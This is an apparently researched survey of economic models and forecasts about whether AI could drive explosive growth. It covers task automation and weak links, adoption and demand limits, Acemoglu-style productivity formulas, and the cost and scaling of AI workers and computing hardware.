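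Even the larger figures would not necessarily mean explosive growth. A gain of 138 percent spread over 20 years adds about 4.4 percent a year, and slow adoption by firms would spread it over a longer period. Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which machines do 95 percent of tasks at no cost and people must always do the rest. With σ at 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if inputs stay in their current tasks and about 72-fold if they move to the remaining tasks. After that, output can grow only as fast as people improve at the last 5 percent. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which activities whose productivity grows slowly absorb a growing share of total spending.

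### How much past growth came from automation

To put numbers on the model, Jones and Tonetti measured how much automation contributed to past growth in the United States. A switch from workers to machines adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as machines keep improving faster than people would have. Productivity growth therefore has two parts:

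growth of productivity = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus growth from all other sources.

Jones and Tonetti took total productivity growth and capital's share from official accounts, for private business from 1950 to 2023 and for five industries. No official series records when machines took over each task, so they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches and summarises sources. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do. For car making, their examples included engine assembly, windshield installation and factory management. They then asked how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did a third of private-business tasks in 1950,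 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on the ones that remain, which raises output per worker. With σ at 0.3, this effect adds 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percentage points a year. That is slightly more than the 2.3 percent annual growth in the productivity term that multiplies labour, so the baseline is −0.1 percent. Since capital's share averaged 35 percent and total productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, the formula above implies that machines improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

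This estimate also depends on which tasks firms automate first. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. If newly automated tasks use more labour than average, the estimate of 3.6 points is a lower bound.

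Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving at their actual pace, but firms had used them only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950. As those tasks became cheap, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent. Further improvements in the machines would have helped less and less, and the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth. When they instead limited machines to the tasks automated by 1987, the loss ranged from 20 percent in computer making to 57 percent in car making. On this evidence, growth came mostly from using fast-improving machines for more tasks.

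The 87 percent depends on values that nobody knows well. With σ at 0.1 it falls to 57 percent, and with σ at 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, which means productivity would have fallen. The ChatGPT estimates matter even more. If the true automation rate were half the estimated rate, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points of productivity growth. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to measure the error.

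The thought experiment also leaves inventors' behaviour unchanged. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research effort would presumably shift if firms could not automate new tasks, so the figure does not predict what a ban on automation in 1950 would have done.

### Projections of a slow acceleration

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the idea equation of semi-endogenous growth, with λ at 1 and β at 3. Research uses a share of total output, so automation helps research as much as production. Better ideas improve machines, firms then automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Unlike in the static examples, workers can move to tasks that are not yet automated. People improve at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a rate that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

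They run the model in two ways. In the first, machines keep improving relative to people at the pace seen in private business, 3.6 points a year. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer sector, where the gap was 9.5 points. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls the second case "Moore's Law everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

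| Version (2026) | History continues: extra income by 2040 | Extra income by 2060 | Computer pace everywhere: growth in 2030 | Growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January (version 0.3) | 4% | 19% | – | – |
| March (version 0.4) | 3% | 13% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| May (slides) | 4% | 15% | 7.3% | 13.0% |

Extra income is the gain over an economy that keeps growing at its initial rate. The plotted points in the May slides have no dates, but they appear to fall in the same years as in the earlier versions.

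In the March version, growth rises only from 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent by 2075 if historical trends continue. For the first 75 years, growth is nearly the same whether machines eventually do everything, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. After that, full automation leads to explosive growth, while a permanent human share brings growth down to a low rate set by how fast people improve. In the latter case, capital's share of income falls to zero because all spending goes to the scarce human tasks.

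In the March version, income at the computer sector's pace becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The dates in this case can no longer be right, because the simulation begins in 2020 with growth above 4 percent, twice the actual trend. The simulation better describes what might happen 10 or 20 years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. Growth of 13 percent would be faster than China's 10 percent a year during its long boom, so the acceleration is slow only compared with forecasts of explosive growth within a few years. Jones expects AI to change the world far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

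How strongly growth feeds on itself in this model depends on a number Φ (phi):

Φ ≈ [improvement of people + automation rate/(1−σ)] / growth of total output.

If Φ is above 1, growth explodes unless some tasks are always done by people. If Φ is below 1, output per person eventually grows at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. With 0.5 percent for people, 1.7 percent for automation and 3 percent for total output, Φ is close to 1. Jones and Tonetti's more exact value is 0.95, which implies growth of 19 percent a year in the very long run. In the computer case, Φ is about 2.

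A result this close to the threshold is sensitive to the assumed parameters. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts Φ to 1.3, so growth would explode even if past trends continued. Halving the automation rate lowers Φ to about 0.57, and long-run growth would then be only 1.3 percent. The forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive, because growth changes slowly when Φ is anywhere near 1. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time until an explosion, 1/((Φ−1)g), where g is initial growth. With Φ at 1.3 and growth at 2 percent, the formula gives 167 years. In the computer case it gives 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full simulation.

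### Whether σ is low, and whether it will stay low

Jones and Tonetti infer σ between tasks from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, since no study they cite measures it directly. These estimates are usually below 1. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed many such studies and found a mean of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5 to 0.7, and Alwyn Young finds about 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on σ between tasks, because firms also automate more tasks when machines get cheaper, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other. A later version of their paper uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises their conclusions.

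The size of the gain depends heavily on σ. If half of all inputs become free and the rest stay fixed, output rises by 19 percent when σ is 0.2 and fivefold when σ is 0.7.

The collapse in the price of computing offers a second kind of evidence. If σ were above 1, it would have increased the share of income that computers earn. Their share of private-business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late-1990s boom, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Firms bought far more computing power, but its price fell even faster, as we would expect if σ were below 1. This is the most persuasive single fact in favour of weak links. However, the data were released in 2024, so they leave out spending on AI data centres in 2025 and 2026.

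Neither kind of evidence shows what σ would be if half of all tasks cost nothing. Economists estimate σ from the much smaller changes in prices and quantities that have occurred, and they assume it is the same everywhere because this simplifies the maths. Firms also redesign their work around whatever is cheap. The model allows for this by treating a new method as a better way to do an old task. Farmers, for example, have tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the model, such redesign counts as faster automation and leaves σ unchanged, so a low σ alone doesn't show that growth will stay slow.

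### Whether research would turn to the weak links

The model has only one stock of ideas, and each new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that inventors would have strong economic incentives to work on the bottleneck tasks. The weak-link theory supports this objection, because a machine that can do one of these tasks becomes more valuable as their share of spending grows.

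However, inventors have had this incentive to replace expensive labour since at least 1950, and the measured automation rate already includes whatever success they had. That rate has stayed near 2 percent a year for private business and slowed slightly after 2000. The objection would change the forecast only if AI made research on bottlenecks more productive than it used to be, as well as more profitable.

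Coey suggests that AI could lower β by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and raise λ by helping them choose better experiments. Jones and Tonetti hold both values fixed. Coey also points out that they pool AI research with all other research, which leaves out the loop in which AI improves AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model that loop separately.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers, which firms could accumulate through a separate stream of investment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an AI worker already counts as capital and can perfectly replace a person at any task it can do. A separate category would therefore change little unless AI workers could soon do the tasks that people keep doing for decades in the model. Jones and Tonetti estimate how difficult those tasks are by fitting a curve to automation since 1950 and extending it to the 19 percent of tasks that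 people still do.

Finally, Coey suggests that people and machines might do the bottleneck tasks together. Jones and Tonetti defend their low figure for human improvement by asking how much better a college graduate without a computer would be at writing essays today than in 1950. The answer is probably not much, but most people who write essays now have a computer, and many have an AI assistant. If better AI made people 3 percent more productive each year at the tasks they keep, even an economy with permanent weak links could grow by 3 percent a year.

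Coey concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them, and does not estimate how much faster growth would be under any of the five proposals.

### Whether past automation is a guide

Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model's logic but rejects the forecast. On this view, AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems that learn one task at a time gave way to systems whose learning carries over between tasks. Data on automation that end between 2017 and 2023 would barely show the change. The post predicts robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, and annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Some weak links, such as energy, would remain, but few would involve human labour, so slow human improvement would no longer limit output.

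Jones and Tonetti give examples of work they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. This forecast rests mainly on software benchmarks, especially tests by the evaluation group METR in which AI completes increasingly long tasks, and on the assumption that physical work will follow the same pattern. Two robotics papers cited in the post show progress in dexterity, but do not show that robots could do most physical jobs at a competitive cost by 2030.

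Jones gives examples of how long the last steps can take. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. They do much besides reading scans, and automating some of a job's tasks can make the rest more valuable. If AI can do every task in a job, as a self-driving car might for an Uber driver, wages fall instead.

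These cases involve systems that engineers built for one purpose. They are weaker evidence about AI that can learn many jobs at once, because progress on one bottleneck would also help with others. Jones and Tonetti partly allow for this with their computer case, but even that case assumes a speed based on an industry's past.

The two sides therefore differ mostly about how fast machines will take over the tasks that people still do. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, people will still do half of today's tasks after about 40 years. At the computer sector's rate of roughly 4 percent, machines would take over half in 17 years. Bayesian Investor expects people to lose nearly all the tasks that matter for growth within about four years. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the automation rate had risen substantially in the software industry by 2017, but not in private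 business as a whole.

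## The case that adoption and spending keep growth in single digits

Even if machines could do almost every task by 2030, output would rise only as firms put them to work and customers bought the results. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect these steps to keep growth in advanced economies below 10 percent a year for at least the next 10 to 15 years. They call faster growth "extremely unlikely" and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They hold this view even though they write that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll bet money that US income per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year to 2033.

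### Thinking in levels of income

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions growth of 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas suggest starting instead with how much richer people will be in 15 years and working out the growth rate from that. If income rises by a factor of M in T years, yearly growth is M^(1/T) − 1.

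| Yearly growth | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,620 times |

Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Moll and Imas offer this baseline as a judgement and say that the uncertainty is enormous. The rate is higher than most economists' forecasts, which are below 3 percent according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). It is also close to the AI experts' most optimistic forecast in a Forecasting Research Institute survey, which was 5.3 percent according to Smith's *Roundup #88* (2026).

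The arithmetic is useful for checking careless forecasts, but it is not evidence about AI. People may be no better at judging which income levels are plausible than which growth rates are. During China's boom, output grew about 10 percent a year and quadrupled in 15 years, which few people would have predicted.

Growth will not reach the required average immediately, so later years must exceed that average to make up for slow early ones. If growth rises evenly from 2 percent, it must reach about 7.5 percent in the fifteenth year for income to double over those fifteen years.

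### A textbook model that does explode

Moll and Imas stress that standard theory does not rule out double-digit growth. They get a short-term explosion in growth from an extended version of Solow's model, the kind they teach to undergraduates, because automation replaces labour with capital, which weakens diminishing returns.

In the earlier example of the standard model, α, the weight of capital in production, was one third, and growth stopped at 8 units of capital and 2 units of output per worker. If automation raises α to 0.9, output per worker rises to 8^0.9, or 6.5. People then invest 1.3 units while 0.4 units of capital wear out, so capital grows by 11 percent a year and output by 10 percent, without any new ideas. If α took ten years to rise, the rise in output from 2 to 6.5 would add another 12.5 percent a year during that decade.

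This calculation assumes that machines are as useful in newly automated tasks as in old ones, that firms buy them promptly and that customers want everything they make. Moll and Imas group such hidden assumptions into five conditions, and argue that double-digit growth requires all of them:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
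3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

### Organisations change slowly

Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman's description of monetary policy. They also argue that adding AI to the economy differs from adding a million workers. A new employee can step into an existing job with a supervisor and defined responsibilities, but a firm often has to redesign the work before AI can do it.

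In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will be the main limit on how fast it has effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. They do not treat these limits as fixed, and want to know whether computer simulation could make drug testing faster and how regulators would have to change.

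Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that performed much worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests.

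Uneven adoption holds back total growth because GDP growth is an average of growth across industries, weighted by each industry's share of spending. If industries with a fifth of all spending grow by 30 percent a year and the rest grow by 2 percent, the economy grows by 7.6 percent. For total growth to stay at 10 percent, the fast industries would need to hold 29 percent of all spending.

### Spending moves to what stays expensive

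Keeping that share is difficult because people spend less on things that become very cheap. Imas gives the example of artificial light in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* Its real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but nobody wanted 40,000 times as much light, so lighting became a tiny part of the economy.

Suppose the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the fast industries and the rest of the economy is 0.6. If the fast industries' output keeps growing by 30 percent a year, their share of spending falls from 20 percent to 10 percent in five years and to about 5 percent in ten. Growth of the whole economy therefore drops from 7.6 percent to 4.8 percent after five years and 3.3 percent after ten. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift to messy jobs that are hard to automate, to scarce physical inputs, and to "relational goods", where the buyer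 values contact with a person.

This is the weak-link argument applied to spending instead of tasks, and it depends on automation staying within the same industries. The default setting that Potlogea and Ho use in the *GATE* simulation corresponds to a σ of about 0.61, almost the same as in this example. Growth in the simulation still passes 20 percent, because machines keep taking over new tasks and investment is enormous. Predicting whether growth will stay in single digits therefore requires an estimate of how fast automation spreads, as well as the value of σ.

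### Whether anyone buys the extra output

If AI took most jobs, many people who now live on wages would have nothing to spend. Imas imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment owned by 10 other people. Each owner wants no more than 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing and the owners buy 200 items in all, although the machines could produce 10,000.

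Imas turns this into a model in which demand determines output:

Y = c/(1 − m)

Here c is the consumption people want regardless of their income, and m is the fraction of any extra income they spend. Workers spend 90 percent of extra income and owners 20 percent. If workers receive 60 percent of all income, m is 0.62. With c at 38, output is then 100. If AI cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, m falls to 0.235. Lower prices raise c, but only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output therefore falls to 52.

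How far the workers' share can drop before output starts to fall depends heavily on how much c rises. With c at 40, output starts to fall once the share drops below 57 percent, but if c doubled to 76, the share would have to drop below 6 percent.

This version leaves out investment, but owners' savings could also pay for new machines. When Imas adds investment, it has to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep output at 100. Firms are unlikely to invest that much if they expect few customers.

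Imas nevertheless thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy. People keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel, and governments could give everyone a stake in the machines through a public investment fund like Alaska's. The more likely effect is slower growth than the technology would allow.

AI companies are investing as if they will have enough customers. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a calculation in which their spending makes sense only if they expect AI to raise productivity by about 170 percent, though they may be overbuilding to beat their rivals. Even if output rose by 170 percent in 15 years, growth would average 6.8 percent a year.

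### Cyberattacks and automated research

Cyberattacks would slow growth for long only if they kept causing losses. A single attack that cost 5 percent of a year's output would reduce growth once. Attacks that destroyed 5 percent of capital every year would act like extra wear and tear, and would take 5 percentage points off growth in an economy where machines do all the work.

In automated research, Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. If technological progress depends on open-ended research, it may not speed up as much as benchmarks suggest.

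Moll and Imas are too strict, however, in requiring explosive technology growth in every case. In the worked example above, output grew by 10 percent a year with no new ideas. Faster research becomes essential if AI workers are expensive or if robots cannot yet do physical jobs, because they must then be made cheaper and more capable.

Requiring five conditions at once can also make a result look less likely than it is, if the conditions are treated as independent. Five independent conditions, each with a 55 percent chance of holding, would all hold only 5 percent of the time. But an AI system that could automate research would probably also be easier for firms to adopt and better at messy jobs, so meeting one condition would raise the odds of meeting the others.

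### The formula behind the lowest estimates

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise US productivity by less than 1 percent in total over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the calculation:

productivity gain = share of tasks that AI can affect × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs.

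The reasoning comes from Hulten's theorem, the standard economic result that a small improvement in one input raises total output in proportion to that input's share of total costs. A 27 percent cost cut from AI therefore adds little to total output if it applies only to work that makes up a small share of total costs.

Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66 percent. Aghion and Bunel's give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8 percent. No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but multiplying them makes the second estimate about ten times the first.

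Acemoglu's first two inputs together mean that AI affects about 5 percent of output. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains why he chose such a low figure. AI quickly learns "easy" tasks, where anyone can check the result. In "hard" tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers, success depends on context and may not be obvious, so AI can only imitate the average person. Workers then move from call centres and data processing to health care, education and skilled trades, where AI contributes little.

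In 2026, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues updated the inputs for three scenarios that run to 2030. Their work is the Anthropic economic model that Moll and Imas cite.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that firms automate | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
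| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Total productivity gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| Gain per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Korinek and colleagues state cost savings as logarithms, converted here to ordinary percentages. Their inputs are assumptions, so they do not show which of the 2024 estimates was right. Their modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's figures, and their range for automation by firms, 20 to 60 percent, includes both earlier values.

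AI progress since 2024 is mostly evidence about which tasks AI can affect. Research mathematics turned out to be "easy" in Acemoglu's sense because a computer can check a proof, so more tasks are easy than it seemed. The gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe supports Acemoglu's doubts about the hard tasks.

Moll and Imas's baseline requires far larger productivity gains from AI than Acemoglu's. It raises annual growth from 2 percent to 4 or 5 percent, an increase of 2 to 3 percentage points. In Solow's model with a capital share (α) of one third, each extra point of productivity growth eventually yields 1.5 points of output growth, because capital grows too. AI must therefore add 1.3 to 2 points to productivity growth, two to three times Aghion and Bunel's figure and close to the average in the extreme scenario.

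Acemoglu's formula cannot produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. If AI affected every task, firms automated all of them and costs fell to zero, the gain would equal labour's share of costs. Aghion and Bunel's value for that share is 57 percent, which gives a gain of 4.6 percent a year for ten years, after which growth would return to normal. The formula works well for measuring small changes, but it cannot show that AI's effects will be small, because it leaves out the output that pays for more AI workers and the ideas those workers find.

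### Delays that AI-run firms could avoid

Many delays come from changing existing organisations. Managers have to retrain staff, redesign procedures and sometimes give up their own positions. A new firm with mostly AI workers would have no old routines to replace, and could take customers from rivals that are slower to adapt.

Such firms would still need time to grow. If they started with 1 percent of output, and the ratio of their output to everyone else's doubled every two years, they would produce half of all output after about 13 years, near the end of Moll and Imas's period. If the ratio doubled every year, they would get there in less than seven years.

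Other delays would affect AI-run firms at least as much. A clinical trial has to wait for patients to respond to the drug. Factories and power lines take time to build, and hospitals are unlikely to trust a new supplier with patients' lives straight away. Bans on AI legal advice would hurt an AI-run law firm more than a traditional one. Governments could lift such bans, but that is a political decision that better AI would not necessarily speed up.

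In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that poorer countries have often reached double-digit growth while catching up with richer ones. Human institutions can evidently cope with that pace. However, those countries were largely copying machines and methods that already worked elsewhere, and the first economies to reorganise around AI would have no example to copy. Later adopters could copy the first successful firms, so adoption may start slowly and then speed up.

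### Fifteen years and the long run

Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, and their forecast has little bearing on either date. On the even path described above, growth reaches 7.5 percent in the fifteenth year. If it kept rising at the same pace, it would pass 10 percent six or seven years later. The delay is longer in Jones and Tonetti's model, where people might not detect a growth explosion until after 2100, as Coey notes.

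Slow adoption can only postpone rapid growth, because firms eventually finish reorganising. Spending patterns could limit growth for much longer if people always want some things that require human attention or scarce land.

Forecasters disagree about the long run as well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The superforecasters' median answer was 5 percent, and the experts' was 25 percent. Participants then read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent, while the experts' did not change. In a later study, 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each on the opposing side's case, and their forecasts did not converge either.

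Because the question ran to 2100, adoption delays of ten or twenty years cannot explain much of this gap. Asterisk's 2026 essay attributes it to weak arguments on both sides, which give people little reason to give up their existing beliefs about how the world changes. Its example is Jones and Tonetti's model, which produces either ordinary or explosive growth depending on the assumptions.

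## Labour supply: can AI workers be multiplied like machines?

In the standard model, the workforce grows about as fast as the population, however much employers would pay for more workers. AI breaks that link only if an additional AI worker costs less than the person it replaces, firms can add millions of these workers within a few years, and they can do the jobs that limit output. Computing capacity is already growing far faster than any human workforce. The cost of a complete AI worker and its ability to do physical work are much less certain.

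### What an AI worker costs

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) decline to publish a series of token prices because large customers may not pay the posted rates, and because a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens to finish the job.

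The cost of a fixed level of performance is a better guide. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. Spending rose about 2.4-fold each year and output about 21-fold, so the cost per unit of output fell by nearly 90 percent a year. At that rate, work that cost $100 at the start of 2024 cost little more than $1 by the end of 2025.

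Cheaper hardware accounted for less than half of the fall in cost. Computing capacity roughly tripled each year, but the cost of a unit of computing fell by only about 20 percent a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Costs fell for work that AI could already do. Harder tasks need newer models, which often use much more computing.

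The natural comparison for an AI that could replace a whole worker is that worker's salary. US output is about $31.5 trillion in 2026. If labour receives 53.5 percent of that, as in Acemoglu's formula, employers pay an average of about $105,000 a year for each of roughly 160 million workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for one AI worker would cost $15,000 at 2023 prices, if the brain performs 10^15 operations a second and software matches its efficiency. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, which would raise the cost to between $150,000 and $15 million. If each year 30 percent of the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete, its owner wants a 10 percent return, and electricity and upkeep cost another 10 percent of the purchase price, the yearly cost is half the purchase price. The payback time is the purchase price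 divided by the yearly saving on labour, net of electricity and upkeep.

| Brain's operations per second | Hardware for one AI worker | Yearly cost | Payback if it replaces one person | Payback if it works day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | $15,000 | $7,500 | 2 months | 12 days |
| 10^16 | $150,000 | $75,000 | 20 months | 4 months |
| 10^17 | $1.5 million | $750,000 | never | 5 years |
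| 10^18 | $15 million | $7.5 million | never | never |

In the last column, each machine counts as more than four jobs, because a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Even so, a payback time of five years is too long for hardware that lasts about three.

An AI worker could therefore be cheap or too expensive to use, depending on how much computing the brain does, which researchers know only to within a factor of a thousand. The brain is also only a rough guide, because software may need far less computing than a brain for some jobs and far more for others. The example leaves out robot bodies, human supervision and the losses when many copies work together.

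### How fast the stock can grow

Combined capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Company forecasts imply about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. The 2026 figure equals 2.4 percent of US GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. However, some of the five companies' spending goes abroad or into ordinary warehouses and offices.

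If all $755 billion were spent on hardware at $150,000 per AI worker, it would add five million workers, equal to about 3 percent of the US workforce. At $15,000 each, it would add 50 million.

One way to compare the human and AI workforces, based on Restrepo's model, is to measure people by the computing power needed to replace them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22 operations a second. About 3.5 billion people work. The next table shows how long AI workers would take to match human workers in number if software were as efficient as the brain.

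| Brain's operations per second | Growth in computing needed | Years if capacity triples yearly | Years if it grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 350-fold | 5 | 26 |
| 10^16 | 3,500-fold | 7 | 37 |
| 10^17 | 35,000-fold | 10 | 47 |
| 10^18 | 350,000-fold | 12 | 57 |

If capacity kept tripling every year, the thousandfold uncertainty about the brain would shift the date by only about six years. The growth rate matters more, and the recent rate cannot last long. On Korinek and McKelvey's figures, capacity tripled each year because spending rose 2.4-fold and the computing that a dollar buys rose 1.25-fold. If spending stayed level, capacity would grow by 25 percent a year, as in the last column.

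The five companies' investment cannot outgrow the economy for long. If it kept rising by 44 percent a year, the rate Wachter and Wachter expect for 2027, it would reach the same share of GDP by about 2032 as all US private investment has today.

Computing may also stop getting cheaper so quickly. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) show that the performance per dollar of ordinary processors grew 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. The graphics chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms could make up for this. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware contributed only a 45-fold increase.

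Firms also need a way to fund the expansion. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) uses "breakaway" to mean the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI workers can pay for further automation without any savings from wages.

In the worked example, growth in the stock of AI workers depends heavily on the cost of hardware. An AI worker that uses $150,000 of hardware and replaces one person earns about $90,000 a year after electricity and upkeep. If its owner reinvests 30 percent of that, the $27,000 does not cover the $45,000 of hardware that wears out each year, so the stock can grow only with outside finance. If the hardware cost $15,000, reinvesting 30 percent would provide about $31,000 a year against $4,500 of wear, and the stock could almost triple in a year. Growth would slow as AI workers became common and the price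 of their work fell.

### Memory, electricity and rising prices

The simplest growth models, including Y = BK, assume that the millionth AI worker costs as much as the thousandth. But Carollo and colleagues find that the rush to build data centres in 2026 has raised the prices of memory chips and other direct inputs. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. Together these increases have raised headline inflation, and Carollo and colleagues think prices may rise further while demand exceeds production capacity.

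*AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (The News International, 2026) describes a Minneapolis Fed study of prices for video and information-processing equipment. These prices fell by 6.5 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, but had risen by 12.2 percent in July 2026. The study attributes more of the increase to AI demand than to tariffs. *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026) reports a JPMorgan estimate that some memory chips will cost as much as 400 percent more at the end of 2026 than in 2024. Apple raised the prices of laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent.

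Soto and colleagues identify high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, as an increasingly binding constraint. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's supply of the main type of computer memory and most of the high-bandwidth kind. If memory made up a fifth of the cost of the $150,000 machine and its price rose fivefold, the machine would cost $270,000. The payback time for replacing one person would rise from 20 months to three years, about as long as the hardware lasts.

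Electricity is a more local limit. The Richmond Fed reports that northern Virginia has 13 percent of the world's data-centre capacity and its data centres used more than a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023. Rugaber reports that electricity prices are rising as data centres take a growing share of new generating capacity.

High prices give chipmakers and power companies a reason to expand, so such shortages should ease. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that computing may earn very high returns at first but eventually only the same return as other capital, though this may take a long time. Their model also includes a case in which a fixed supply of minerals ends growth. The price rises of 2026 look more like a temporary shortage, because new factories can make more memory.

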